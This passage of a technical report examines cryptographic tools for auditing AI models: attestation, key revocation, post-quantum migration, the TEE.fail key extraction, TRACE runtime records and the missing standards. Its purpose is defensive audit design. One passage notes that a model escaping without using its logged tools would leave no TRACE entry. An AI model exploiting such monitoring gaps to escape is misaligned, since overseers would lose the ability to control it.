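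| Entry on the list | Who should sign it | What could go wrong without the signature |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the weights | The evaluators | The developer could substitute a model that nobody tested |
| Fingerprint of the hidden instructions and decoding policy | The evaluators and the developer | The tested settings could differ from those that users get |
| Fingerprint of the program in the TEE | The developer and the tester | The program could leak the weights or the questions |
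| Accepted chip models and firmware versions | The developer, the tester and the regulator | One side could choose hardware with a known weakness |

Separate signatures work better here than a threshold signature, because an investigator may later need to know who approved a faulty entry. The parties also need a deadline for responding to updates. Even a routine security fix changes a program's fingerprint, so the corrected version will fail attestation until everyone has signed the new entry.

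### Who may unlock the weights

In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released a draft standard for controlling where a model can run after its weights leave the developer's servers. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes how this standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, works. The developer encrypts the weights and signs a list of conditions that the receiving hardware and software must meet. A service called a key broker then decides whether to release the decryption key:

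1. The program that wants to use the weights asks the broker for a single-use random number.
2. The processor, and the GPU if the conditions require it, produce an attestation that covers this number, the program's fingerprint and a temporary public key.
3. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, whether anyone has revoked them, and whether the attestation is recent.
4. If everything matches the developer's conditions, the broker encrypts the weights' key so that only this program can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

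For claim (c), this would standardise the checks a developer makes before releasing weights to a TEE. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence, because it runs the broker and the program together on an ordinary computer, with invented attestations and a placeholder key. Its 91 test cases check the protocol's logic but skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The broker also can't detect a stolen attestation key unless someone has revoked it.

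In Pogorelec's account, the developer sets the conditions, which suits a company that wants to protect its weights from customers. A regulator might want a say as well, for example to stop the developer from withdrawing the model halfway through a test. With secret sharing, the developer could split the decryption key among three brokers, run by the developer, the regulator and an independent laboratory, so that any two could unlock the weights. The regulator and the laboratory could then continue the test without the developer's consent, but they could also unlock the weights for some other purpose. To prevent this, the developer could insist that its own broker always take part, but it could then stop the test.

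The standard also lets the developer withdraw access. But a program that already has the key can keep using it unless its code requires it to request access from the broker again at regular intervals. The developer therefore has to check for that requirement before approving the program's fingerprint.

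## Revoking keys and replacing algorithms

A prepared regulator can replace a stolen signing key within days, but it then has to decide which documents signed with that key it still trusts. Replacing a key or an algorithm built into a chip can mean buying a new chip. This concern became more pressing in December 2026, when the US government said AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use.

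### After a theft

Revocation means declaring a key or certificate no longer valid before it expires. Suppose an intruder copies the evaluators' signing key in the example audit. The response has five steps:

1. The evaluators notice the theft. This is harder than it sounds, because they still have the original key. One method is for the regulator to accept only signatures that appear in a public log. The evaluators can then compare the log with their HSM's records and spot any signature they did not make.
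2. They warn the certificate authority, the regulator and the developer through a channel that does not depend on the stolen key. There is one exception. The authority can accept a revocation request signed with the stolen key from anybody, since a stranger who can sign it has just proved that the key leaked.
3. The authority revokes the certificate, usually by adding its serial number to a signed list that verifiers download. A verifier that updates its copy once a week may accept forgeries for another seven days.
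4. The evaluators generate a new key, and the authority checks their identity again before certifying it. If the old key were enough to vouch for a new one, the thief could apply too.
5. The regulator decides which old signatures still count.

The last step is difficult because a signature carries no reliable date. Say the evaluators signed a report on 1 March, the intruder copied the key on 10 April, and the evaluators found out on 2 May. In June the intruder can still sign a false report and date it 1 March, and both reports will pass the mathematical check.

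A trusted timestamp distinguishes the real report from the forged one. When the evaluators sign the real report, they send its fingerprint, but not the report itself, to a timestamp authority, which adds the current time, signs the two together and returns the result. The intruder cannot get a March timestamp in June unless the authority cheats or its own key is stolen. The regulator can therefore keep everything timestamped before 10 April and reject the rest. One timestamp on the top hash of a Merkle tree covers a whole day's evidence, so few timestamps are needed.

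The cut-off has to be the earliest date on which the theft could have happened. If the regulator used 2 May, it would accept three weeks of possible forgeries. If investigators cannot date the break-in, the safe cut-off may be the day the evaluators created the key, and timestamps could not validate any of the reports signed with it. The evaluators would have to sign the reports again from their own records. That works for a commitment to the weights, which they can recompute from the files, but not for the record of a test that nobody can repeat.

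Timestamps also make it harder for a developer to blame a false compute declaration on a stolen key. The excuse fails if the declaration was timestamped before the alleged theft.

### Lost attestation keys

In 2025, researchers obtained attestation keys from fully updated machines. The attack, known as TEE.fail, affected the latest TEEs from Intel and AMD. SecurityWeek reports that it also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, which relies on the processor's TEE.

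The damage from losing a key depends on the key's place in the chain of certificates. Intel's root key certifies an intermediate authority, which certifies each processor's key. The processor's key certifies the keys that sign attestation reports. Losing the root key would discredit every Intel TEE, while losing one processor's key would discredit only the reports that chain to that processor.

For claim (c), one processor's key is enough to pass off an unprotected computer as a TEE. The tester would see a valid certificate from Intel. Confirming that the GPU is genuine would not rule out this deception, because the tester relies on the processor's report to know which program controls the GPU.

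Intel and AMD both published advisories, but SC Media reports that neither planned to issue mitigations. The attacks need physical access to the machine, but Schneier (2025) objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that this is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The developer usually has that access in an audit.

Intel said in a notice on its user forum that it had updated its revocation lists to limit the effect of attestations that the researchers had forged with a genuine key. It also warned that the sample checking tool supplied with the researchers' demonstration used a saved copy of the old list and would still accept the forgeries. Intel can only revoke keys that it knows have leaked, and a developer that extracted a key from its own machine would have no reason to report it.

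When new firmware can fix a flaw, Intel publishes the update, machine owners install it, and verifiers start to treat reports from unpatched machines as out of date. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists the action required for each type of processor and stresses that everyone involved has to deploy the updates. A patched processor can derive new attestation keys, but only from a root key that the manufacturer sets permanently. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?*, about a claimed extraction in 2024, explains that these root keys are stored in the chip's fuses, which nobody can rewrite.

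| What went wrong | Can new keys restore trust? | What the audit should do |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw that firmware can fix | Yes, after the update | Reject reports from unpatched machines |
| Someone with physical access extracted an attestation key | Only if nobody can repeat the attack | Move the machine to a neutral building, then issue new keys |
| Someone extracted the root key in the fuses | No | Replace the processor |
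| The machine has to stay with the developer, and no fix exists | No | Wait for hardware that resists the attack, or use another method |

In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a forum user, Elod, asked Intel whether new keys, a physical audit and a lock could together restore trust in a machine. The lock would have to go on before Intel issues the new keys, because an inspector cannot tell whether someone has already copied a key. Evidence from before the lock stays doubtful, even if it has a timestamp, because nobody can say when the copying might have happened.

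### A camera maker revokes every certificate

A signing system can fail even when nobody steals a key. On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) released new software for its Z6III camera that included the Nikon Authenticity Service, which signs photographs according to C2PA, a specification for recording an image's origin and edits. Eight days later Nikon confirmed a fault. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reports that Adam Horshack, a member of a photography forum, had used the camera's multiple-exposure function to get round the authenticity check, so that the camera would sign a false image with a genuine key.

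Nikon suspended the service. It told registered users by email in mid-September that it would also stop issuing certificates; Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* reproduces the email. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon confirmed it would revoke every certificate issued so far and promised a fix.

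Honest photographers lost the feature, and the certificates behind their genuine pictures were revoked along with those behind the fakes. Horshack showed that other checking websites still accepted the falsely signed images, according to heise online's *Photo news*, which agreed with the argument in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Nikon could revoke its certificates, but only the operators of those websites could make them check for revocation.

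Timestamps would not have helped much here. They separate signatures made before a theft from those made after it, and this fault was present from the day the feature launched on the Z6III, so there was no safe period. A bug in the program that signs test records would cause the same problem in the example audit. The tester could repeat the test only if someone had kept the weights, the questions and the exact settings, which is a good reason to require the parties to keep them.

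### What AI systems found in 2026

Unlike a stolen key, which affects one signer, a broken algorithm affects everyone who uses it, and new keys do not help. Hurst (2026) explains in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that public-key cryptography relies on mathematical problems that people have good reason to think would take too much computation to solve, but how hard they are is an open question. In 2026, AI systems started to find better ways of solving some of them.

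The first results affected no cryptography in use. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026) reports that HAWK had survived two years of expert review before the model, working mostly alone for about 60 hours, found a hidden symmetry in it. The attack cut the work of recovering a secret key for the smallest test version from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the key recovery took three hours and 42 minutes on one server with 96 processor cores. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme.

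The same research made an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher, 200 to 800 times faster. But the attack works only on a version with seven of AES-128's ten rounds of scrambling, and it still needs an impractical number of messages chosen by the attacker.

In August, Naskrecki used AI agents to search published research designs for faults and found eight that failed at their stated settings or claims (*AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, 2026). One was a commitment scheme in which a single commitment opens to every possible message. A developer using it for claim (a) could "prove" that any model was the one the evaluators had tested. Another was a scheme for moving encrypted data to a new key, where an attack also recovered the old key. In every case the underlying mathematical problem was still hard, but the designers had made a mistake in what they built on it. This suggests that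 a regulator should prefer old, widely examined designs to new ones, even when the old ones are somewhat slower.

On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST's main post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, rely on the difficulty of lattice problems. One paper describes a new quantum attack on two of these standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and that the other three papers support the security of lattice schemes. FHE also depends on lattice problems, so a real advance in solving them could threaten both the new signatures and the encrypted tests of claim (c).

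Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected and that the public faced no immediate threat. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

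Hurst reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read the NSA's wording as a sign that the common 256-bit elliptic curves were broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst was less sure, because the agency had already favoured larger curves in older guidance. Later reporting fits Valsorda's reading better. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, relays a *New York Times* report that the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography, that Anthropic had known of it since at least October, and that OpenAI reproduced it in November. The cost of an attack is not public.

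Much of the example audit uses elliptic curves, including most certificates and ordinary signatures, the attestation reports of Intel and AMD chips, and the commitments in some proof systems, such as zkLLM. If an attack on elliptic curves became practical, a developer could open an elliptic-curve commitment to different weights. The attack would not expose the secret weights if the developer had mixed a random mask into the commitment, because such a commitment fits every possible set of weights equally well. Commitments and proofs built only from hash functions would be unaffected.

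### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The hypothesis said that the worst-case time to solve it grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. Because the hypothesis is false, the time grows more slowly than any such exponential for large enough n.

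Anyone can write an attack on a hash function as a 3-SAT problem, but the translation makes the problem much larger. Describing SHA-256 this way takes roughly 100,000 variables, one for almost every intermediate bit. As an illustration, an algorithm that needed 2^(n/log₂ n) steps for n variables would take about 2^6000 steps on this problem, whereas guessing inputs until one gives the right fingerprint takes about 2^256 attempts. A general method for 3-SAT would have to be far faster than the hypothesis allows to beat guessing.

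An attack that takes less than exponential time does not necessarily make a scheme useless, either. Such attacks on RSA, a widely used signature and encryption method, have existed for decades, and its users respond with longer keys. The hypothesis also never guaranteed that any signature or hash was secure, because it concerned the hardest cases of 3-SAT, while a signature scheme needs almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to break.

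The refutation removes support for some theoretical results, including lower bounds on the time needed to solve certain lattice problems exactly or nearly exactly. ML-DSA relies on a looser approximation being hard to find, so its security did not depend on those bounds. The undisclosed elliptic-curve weakness is a much better reason for a regulator to change its signatures.

### Larger signatures and earlier deadlines

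NIST published its first post-quantum signature standards, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, in 2024. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. Both standards produce much longer signatures than ECDSA, the common elliptic-curve method.

| Signature scheme | Mathematical basis | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA, 256-bit curve | Elliptic curves | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |
| ML-DSA-44, the smallest version | Lattices | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
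| ML-DSA-87, the largest version | Lattices | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes |
| SLH-DSA-128s, a compact version | Hash functions | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes |

The longer signatures and keys hardly matter in most of the example audit. An attestation report with three certificates contains four signatures and three public keys. Together they take up 448 bytes with ECDSA and about 26 kilobytes with ML-DSA-87, far less than a 19-megabyte FlashProve proof. But if the developer signed each of the 100 million daily answers separately, the signatures would take up 463 gigabytes a day instead of 6.4. The developer should therefore sign one Merkle-tree hash for the whole day's log.

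SLH-DSA suits keys that sign rarely and must last a long time, such as a certificate authority's root key. The evaluators could also sign each report with both SLH-DSA and ML-DSA, and the regulator could require both signatures to be valid. A forger would then have to break both schemes, which rest on unrelated mathematics.

The deadlines have moved quickly. NIST's draft transition plan of November 2024 proposed disallowing ECDSA and RSA signatures after 2035. Hurst reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations with critical systems or high-value data to finish their most important work by 1 January 2031. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto 2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the next deadline under CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved algorithms for national security systems.

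Companies are moving faster than most of these dates require. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that from 15 March 2027 the browser will stop trusting certificate authorities that sign with ECDSA on P-256, a common 256-bit curve. Websites that depend on those authorities will need new certificates. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare has brought its target forward from 2029 to 2027, and that Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, aims to offer quantum-resistant certificates from early February.

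Government systems have a worse record. Hurst notes that US agencies had until December 2009 to start signing their internet address records. Nearly 17 years later, NIST's scans still find federal domains without signatures.

Replacing an algorithm requires removing the old one as well as adding the new one. Hurst points out that if an attacker can forge certificates under an old root key, every verifier that still trusts that key is exposed, even if it also trusts the replacement. The regulator therefore needs to set a date on which its software starts rejecting the old signatures, and to tell the developer and the evaluators early enough for them to switch.

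The algorithms that keep data secret should be replaced first. The NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. If the developer sends its weights to a TEE using elliptic-curve key agreement, anyone who records the transfer may be able to decrypt it once an attack on that method exists, even if the developer has since switched to another.

### Algorithms fixed in silicon

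The regulator can change its own signature software with an update, but algorithms in chips are harder to change. The NSA singles out firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust because their algorithms may be difficult or impossible to change after purchase, and it warns of costly hardware replacement. It advises buyers to require spare processing power and memory for future algorithms. Hurst suggests asking a supplier to demonstrate how to change the algorithm that a device uses to check its firmware. If that requires replacing the circuit board, the buyer can still choose another product.

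Petrie's proposed licensing blocks for AI chips use permanent ECDSA circuits. Ansari notes that the blocks also store the public key in mask ROM, a memory whose contents the factory fixes as part of the chip's layout. If the elliptic curve were broken, anyone who could exploit the weakness could issue unlimited licences, and the licensing authority could not change the key or the algorithm in chips already sold.

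A post-quantum version of the block would not fit in the roughly 40,000 transistors Petrie allows for it. An ML-DSA-44 signature has 19,360 bits, and ordinary on-chip memory uses six transistors per bit, so storing one signature would take about 116,000 transistors. Many blocks could share one larger checking circuit, but an attacker would then need to defeat only that circuit, which would undermine the design's main strength, its thousands of independent blocks.

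Ansari cites estimates that work started in December 2026 would bring such chips into wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Designers would therefore have to choose a signature algorithm now and hope it stayed secure through the 2040s. A design with replaceable algorithms would be safer if new mathematics broke the original one, but whoever controlled the updates could also use them to remove the licence check.

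### Keeping old evidence usable

Audit evidence may have to be kept after the algorithm used to sign it has been retired. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, providers of high-risk systems must keep their technical documentation for ten years. An ECDSA signature added to that documentation at the end of 2026 would have to remain reliable until the end of 2036, a year after NIST's proposed cut-off.

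The regulator can preserve old signatures as evidence without asking every signer to sign again. It can collect each report with its certificates, its old timestamp and the revocation list in force at the time, hash the archive into a Merkle tree, and get a new timestamp that uses ML-DSA or SLH-DSA. The new timestamp shows that the old signatures existed when it was issued. If nobody could forge them at that time, they remain good evidence after the algorithm fails. The same applies to zero-knowledge proofs that use elliptic curves.

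The new timestamp has to come before the first practical attack, and the regulator may not learn when that attack happens. According to the *New York Times*, at least one company had known of the elliptic-curve weakness for about two months before the NSA's warning. Since timestamping an entire archive requires almost no resources, the regulator has little reason to wait for details.

Replacing a weakening hash function takes more work. A new timestamp on an old SHA-256 fingerprint would not fix the fingerprint's weakness, so the regulator has to hash all the original files again with a new function. This is possible only if the regulator has kept the proofs themselves and not just their fingerprints. In the example audit, proofs for one answer in a thousand fill about 690 terabytes a year, which a single machine would need eight days to hash at one gigabyte a second.

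## Which standards exist and which are missing

A regulator that needs a new signature algorithm can choose a finished standard. For proving which model gave an answer, none of the main standards bodies has published a proof system for neural networks, a standard statement for such a proof to cover, or a way to test the software. Attestation standards are further along. The basic formats are finished, but many details are still in draft. International standards for FHE are close to publication, but they don't cover how to check that the server ran the right computation.

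### What the parties have to agree on

Suppose two developers each send the regulator a proof for claim (a) in the example audit. To check both with the same software, and to know that they mean the same thing, everyone has to agree on six layers:

- the algorithms, such as the hash function and the signature scheme;
- the proof system and its security level, usually given in bits (at 100 bits, a forger should need about 2^100 attempts);
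- the format of the evidence, so that one program can read reports from different suppliers;
- the statement, including whether it covers the hidden instructions and the decoding policy;
- the testing of implementations, because correct mathematics does not prevent faulty code;
- the management of keys, from creation to revocation.

A standard for one layer does not make up for a missing standard in another. The version of zkLLM that accepted altered weights used sound algorithms, and its proofs would have fitted any standard format. Only a test of the software exposed the fault.

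### NIST's call for threshold schemes

NIST has finished standards for hashing and signatures. Its main effort on the newer tools is a call for proposals covering threshold schemes, FHE and zero-knowledge proofs. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandao and Peralta, 2026) set out the call in January.

By mid-October, research teams had presented 60 previews in three rounds. Judging by the categories on NIST's list, 40 concern signatures, five FHE and five zero-knowledge proofs, with one team offering both FHE and zero-knowledge proofs. At least three of the previews would let several holders jointly produce ML-DSA signatures, which would suit an audit that needs both shared control and resistance to quantum computers. FlashProve, DeepProve and zkLLM are not on the list.

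A preview is only an outline. Teams that continue must submit a package with a technical specification, open-source reference code, a report on experiments and notes on patents. NIST said it would confirm the deadlines only after the October talks. Public analysis and a report on the submissions will follow. Brandao and Peralta say this report "may include recommendations for future processes", so the call could end without a standard.

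Patents could also limit what a regulator can require. Teams reported that patents or pending patents may apply to 13 of the 60 previews, including two of the five on FHE and two of the three for ML-DSA. A rule requiring one of these methods could force every developer to buy a licence.

In 2024, the Internet Research Task Force published a specification for FROST, a threshold method that produces Schnorr signatures. NIST's notes on threshold Schnorr signatures have been a draft since August 2022.

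### The international standards for FHE and zero-knowledge proofs

In February 2026, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published guidelines on zero-knowledge proofs, ISO/IEC 27565, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*. The guidelines explain how organisations can use such proofs to share less personal data. A typical use would be to prove that a customer is over 18 without revealing their date of birth. The guidelines would not help a regulator decide whether to accept a proof from FlashProve.

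The existing standard for encrypted computation is ISO/IEC's *IT Security techniques* (2019), which its publishers confirmed in October 2024. It covers two older methods, exponential ElGamal and Paillier. Both can add encrypted numbers, but neither can multiply two encrypted numbers, so they cannot run a language model.

A new series, ISO/IEC 28033, covers FHE. National members have been reviewing drafts of Part 1, on general concepts, and Part 2, on exact arithmetic with whole numbers. ISO/IEC records that voting on Part 2 has closed. Part 4, on methods that use lookup tables, is a final draft awaiting ISO/IEC approval. Bitar and colleagues also mention a fifth part, on switching between schemes.

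Part 3 matters most for claim (c) because it covers approximate arithmetic with CKKS. According to *Information security* (2026), a listing by the German standards body DIN, work began in December 2023, the latest draft dates from January 2026, and the next version is numbered as a final draft.

Even a finished series would leave a large gap in the audit, because Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Information security*, excludes checking that the server computed the function correctly. The tester would still need another way to detect a substituted model, such as questions with known scores. According to Bitar and colleagues, the drafts also leave out key management.

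### Attestation formats

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has finished the foundations for attestation. RFC 9334 defines three roles. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier evaluates that evidence, and the relying party decides how to act on the result. In claim (c), these could be the chip, a checking service and the tester. RFC 9711 defines the Entity Attestation Token, a signed message that carries information such as the fingerprint of the running software.

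The IETF's Entity Attestation Token standard doesn't specify which claims a token must contain, so two valid tokens can carry quite different information. Industries narrow the choice with profiles. For example, the Open Compute Project's *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token* specifies an encoding and signature structure for data-centre hardware. An AI regulator would need its own profile, or at least a list of required claims.

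Much of the rest was still in draft in the versions available during 2026:

- IETF's *Attestation Results* (2026), a draft from May, covers how a verifier reports its verdict.
- CoRIM covers lists of approved fingerprints. OpenPRoT, a specification for hardware roots of trust, cites it as an IETF draft.
- IETF's *PKIX Evidence for Remote Attestation* (2025) covers evidence that a key is inside an HSM, which a regulator would want before relying on the evaluators' signatures.
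- Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, propose a signed record of an AI agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning. An agent is a system that uses a model to carry out tasks with tools such as email or databases.

These formats mostly describe a machine at one moment, usually when its software starts, so the report would not show that an attacker took over the software an hour later. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* describes continuous attestation as "largely undefined" and offers version 0.9.6 of a common design for public review. A long test or training run would need continuous attestation or frequent restarts with fresh reports.

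In August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, took over TRACE, a format that combines several of these standards into one record for AI systems.

### Model signing, content provenance and European standards

Model signing is the simplest part of the audit to standardise. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. The software hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The evaluators could use it to record exactly which weights they tested, but like any commitment, the signature does not show which weights the servers have loaded.

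The C2PA specification, which Nikon used for its cameras, also lets a signer label a file as generated by AI. The label is only the signer's claim and does not prove which model weights produced the content.

The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on subjects such as risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity in high-risk AI systems. They missed the original deadline of April 2025, and their first draft for public comment, on quality management, came out in October 2025. The request does not cover proof systems or general-purpose models like the one in the example audit. A standard on record-keeping could still help if it required companies to keep logs in a form that an auditor can later check.

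Testing is the least developed area. Laboratories test HSMs and other cryptographic products against FIPS 140-3, but a certificate covers only the algorithms that NIST has approved. NIST has not approved any FHE scheme or proof system for neural networks, so a supplier of either cannot get the core of its product certified this way.

| Layer | Body and document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | NIST, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA signatures | Published in 2024 |
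| Algorithms | ISO/IEC 18033-6, older homomorphic encryption | Published in 2019, confirmed in 2024 |
| Algorithms | ISO/IEC 28033, FHE | Parts 1 to 3 in draft; Part 4 awaiting final approval |
| Algorithms | NIST, call for threshold schemes, FHE and zero-knowledge proofs | 60 previews by October 2026; full submissions still to come |
| Proof system | ISO/IEC 27565, zero-knowledge proofs for privacy | Published in February 2026; guidance only |
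| Proof system | Proofs about neural networks | No standard |
| Format | IETF, RFC 9334 and RFC 9711 | Published in 2023 and 2025 |
| Format | IETF, attestation results | Draft, May 2026 |
| Format | IETF, agent conversation records | Draft, February 2026 |
| Format | MITRE, continuous attestation | Version 0.9.6, in public review |
| Format | Linux Foundation, TRACE | Version 0.1 launched in June 2026; new governance since August |
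| Format | Open Source Security Foundation, model signing | Version 1.0 released in April 2025 |
| Format | C2PA, content provenance | Published and in commercial use |
| Statement | "This answer came from the evaluated model" | No standard |
| Testing | NIST, FIPS 140-3 | In force, but without FHE or proofs about neural networks |
| Keys | NIST, SP 800-57 | 2020 version in force, revision in draft; no category for FHE evaluation keys |
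| Legal requirements | CEN and CENELEC, standards for the AI Act | First draft opened for comment in October 2025 |

### What a TRACE record contains

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open format for a signed record of how an AI agent or another confidential program ran inside a TEE. OPAQUE, the company behind the Weight Custody Manifest, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. The Coalition for Secure AI now hosts the technical work.

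Each record is an Entity Attestation Token. *TRACE v0.1*, the project's page from shortly before the launch, gives a sample record for an agent that processes payments. The record's main fields show how much work the recipient still has to do.

| Field | What the sample records | What the verifier still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider, name, version and a SHA-256 fingerprint of the weights | Who computed the fingerprint, and whether it matches the evaluated model |
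| Runtime | The type of TEE and the fingerprint of its software | Whether the software is on the approved list, and whether anyone has revoked the chip's key |
| Policy | The fingerprint of the agent's rules, and whether the software was enforcing them | What the rules say, and whether they are good enough |
| Data class | The label "confidential" | Whether the label fits the data |
| Tool transcript | The fingerprint of a log of three tool calls | The log itself, and whether the agent could act without using the logged tools |
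| Build provenance | Which system built the software, and how well protected the build process was | Whether the source code does what it should |
| Appraisal | A checking service's verdict, "affirming" | Whether to trust that service or repeat its work |
| Transparency | A link to an entry in a public log | Whether the entry exists and matches the record |

According to the project, anyone can check each field without contacting the company that issued the record. This would save a regulator from learning a different system for every cloud company. Version 0.1 supports Intel and AMD TEEs and Nvidia's H100, but later versions may break compatibility, according to the project's page.

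*Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* (Mboizi, 2026) notes that a TRACE record does not prove that the model's decisions were correct, safe or lawful. TRACE also does not protect the TEE against attacks that measure side effects such as timing, and it does not record the model's internal reasoning. Anyone with a stolen attestation key, like those extracted in the TEE.fail attack, could sign false records.

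For claim (a), the sample record lacks essential fields for the user's question, the answer and the decoding policy, so it describes the conditions under which the agent ran without tying a particular answer to the weights. A regulator could add those fields in a profile, or combine TRACE with a conversation record like the one Birkholz and colleagues propose.

The sample lists Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose weights Anthropic does not release. A company that runs an agent in its own TEE and sends questions to Anthropic's servers therefore cannot compute the fingerprint of the weights and could only copy a value that Anthropic supplied. To make that value more credible, Anthropic would have to run the model in a TEE too and issue its own record.

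The sample's issue time corresponds to 23 June 2025, while the linked log entry is dated June 2026. The record is only an illustration, but a program that checked signatures and ignored dates would miss such a mismatch in a real one. The sample's public key also uses P-256, one of the elliptic curves that may no longer be safe. The Linux Foundation reports that the Technology Innovation Institute is contributing post-quantum protection so that records stay trustworthy for as long as companies must keep them.

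Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, reports that OPAQUE cited the July attack on Hugging Face as a reason for TRACE. OPAQUE argued that written policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls stayed in force. A TRACE record could show which policy the software had loaded, but it would be less useful once a model had escaped. The project's reference software enforces policy where the agent calls its tools, so a model that escaped without using those tools would leave no entry in the software's log.

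It is too early to tell whether TRACE will become the common format. The Linux Foundation counted almost 135,000 downloads in the first ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the figure is a poor guide to how many organisations use TRACE. Several of the backers also sell the chips and software that the records describe. The move to the Linux Foundation is meant to address this. In its announcement, Imran Siddique of OPAQUE said that no single company gets to define what counts as proof.

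### Proving costs that nobody can compare

A regulator that wants to require proofs needs to know how much computing they will take. Xia and colleagues collected published figures on the computing used by nine proof systems for AI and warned that the figures are not directly comparable, because the systems differ in finite field, rounding, security level and length of text.

Some papers omit details needed for even a rough comparison. The zkGPT paper reports 21.8 seconds for one run of GPT-2 but does not state how long the text was. Xia and colleagues inferred 32 tokens from the size of a matrix, which gives 0.68 seconds per token. If the text was twice that long, the time per token would be half as much.

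The same software can also give very different timings on different machines. The 803 seconds reported in zkLLM were for a 13-billion-parameter model. Xia and colleagues timed one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model and estimated that the full model would take about 25.5 minutes for the same length of text, almost twice as long for a model about half the size. They used a later public version of the code, artificial weights and a different type of A100. Any of these could have contributed to the difference, and nobody can say how much each did without a common test.

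Reported speeds can differ even for a single machine, depending on the number and length of the texts. According to noze, Attestable's 53 tokens a second was for one text of 16,000 tokens, and the company also reported 77 tokens a second for four texts of 4,000. At the higher speed, proving every answer in the example audit would take about 7,500 H100s instead of about 10,900.

DeepProve works with 12-bit integers, and Attestable uses 8-bit integers for matrix products. A prover that rounds more coarsely may be faster because it proves a slightly different, less accurate model, so a fair comparison has to report the loss of accuracy as well as the speed.

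Security levels are harder to spot and more dangerous to ignore. Suppose a proof has 40 rounds of sumcheck, and in each round a cheating prover gets away with a false total if the verifier's challenge hits one of two lucky values. That makes at most 80 lucky values in all. If the challenges come from a field with about 2.1 billion elements, the prover's chance of success is at most

80 / 2,147,483,647 ≈ 1 in 27 million.

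This would be good enough if a verifier sent the challenges live and reported every failure. But most systems derive the challenges by hashing the proof so far, so a cheating prover can try 27 million versions in private and send only the one that works. Designers therefore build each challenge from several field elements. With four, the chance that any one attempt succeeds falls to about 1 in 2^118, but the arithmetic is slower. A prover that skipped this step would look faster in a table of results, but its proofs would be too easy to forge to be of any use.

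Hardware designers have the same problem. Xia and colleagues reviewed 20 devices and programs for speeding up proofs. Their designers measured the speedups against different baselines. Only three had tested their work on neural networks, and they used image models, not language models.

Xia and colleagues propose shared benchmarks with fixed models, text lengths and training steps, along with reference programs and a single list of cost categories. Benchmarks for regulators should also set a minimum security level and a maximum loss of accuracy, because suppliers could otherwise score better by weakening the proof or the model.

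### A security claim without the details

In its August post, Attestable claimed 100 bits of security and resistance to quantum computers without naming the proof system or its settings. noze also found that Attestable described the rounding inconsistently. Attestable wrote in one place that the system proved all non-linear steps in floating point, and in another that it used floating point for "almost all" operations.

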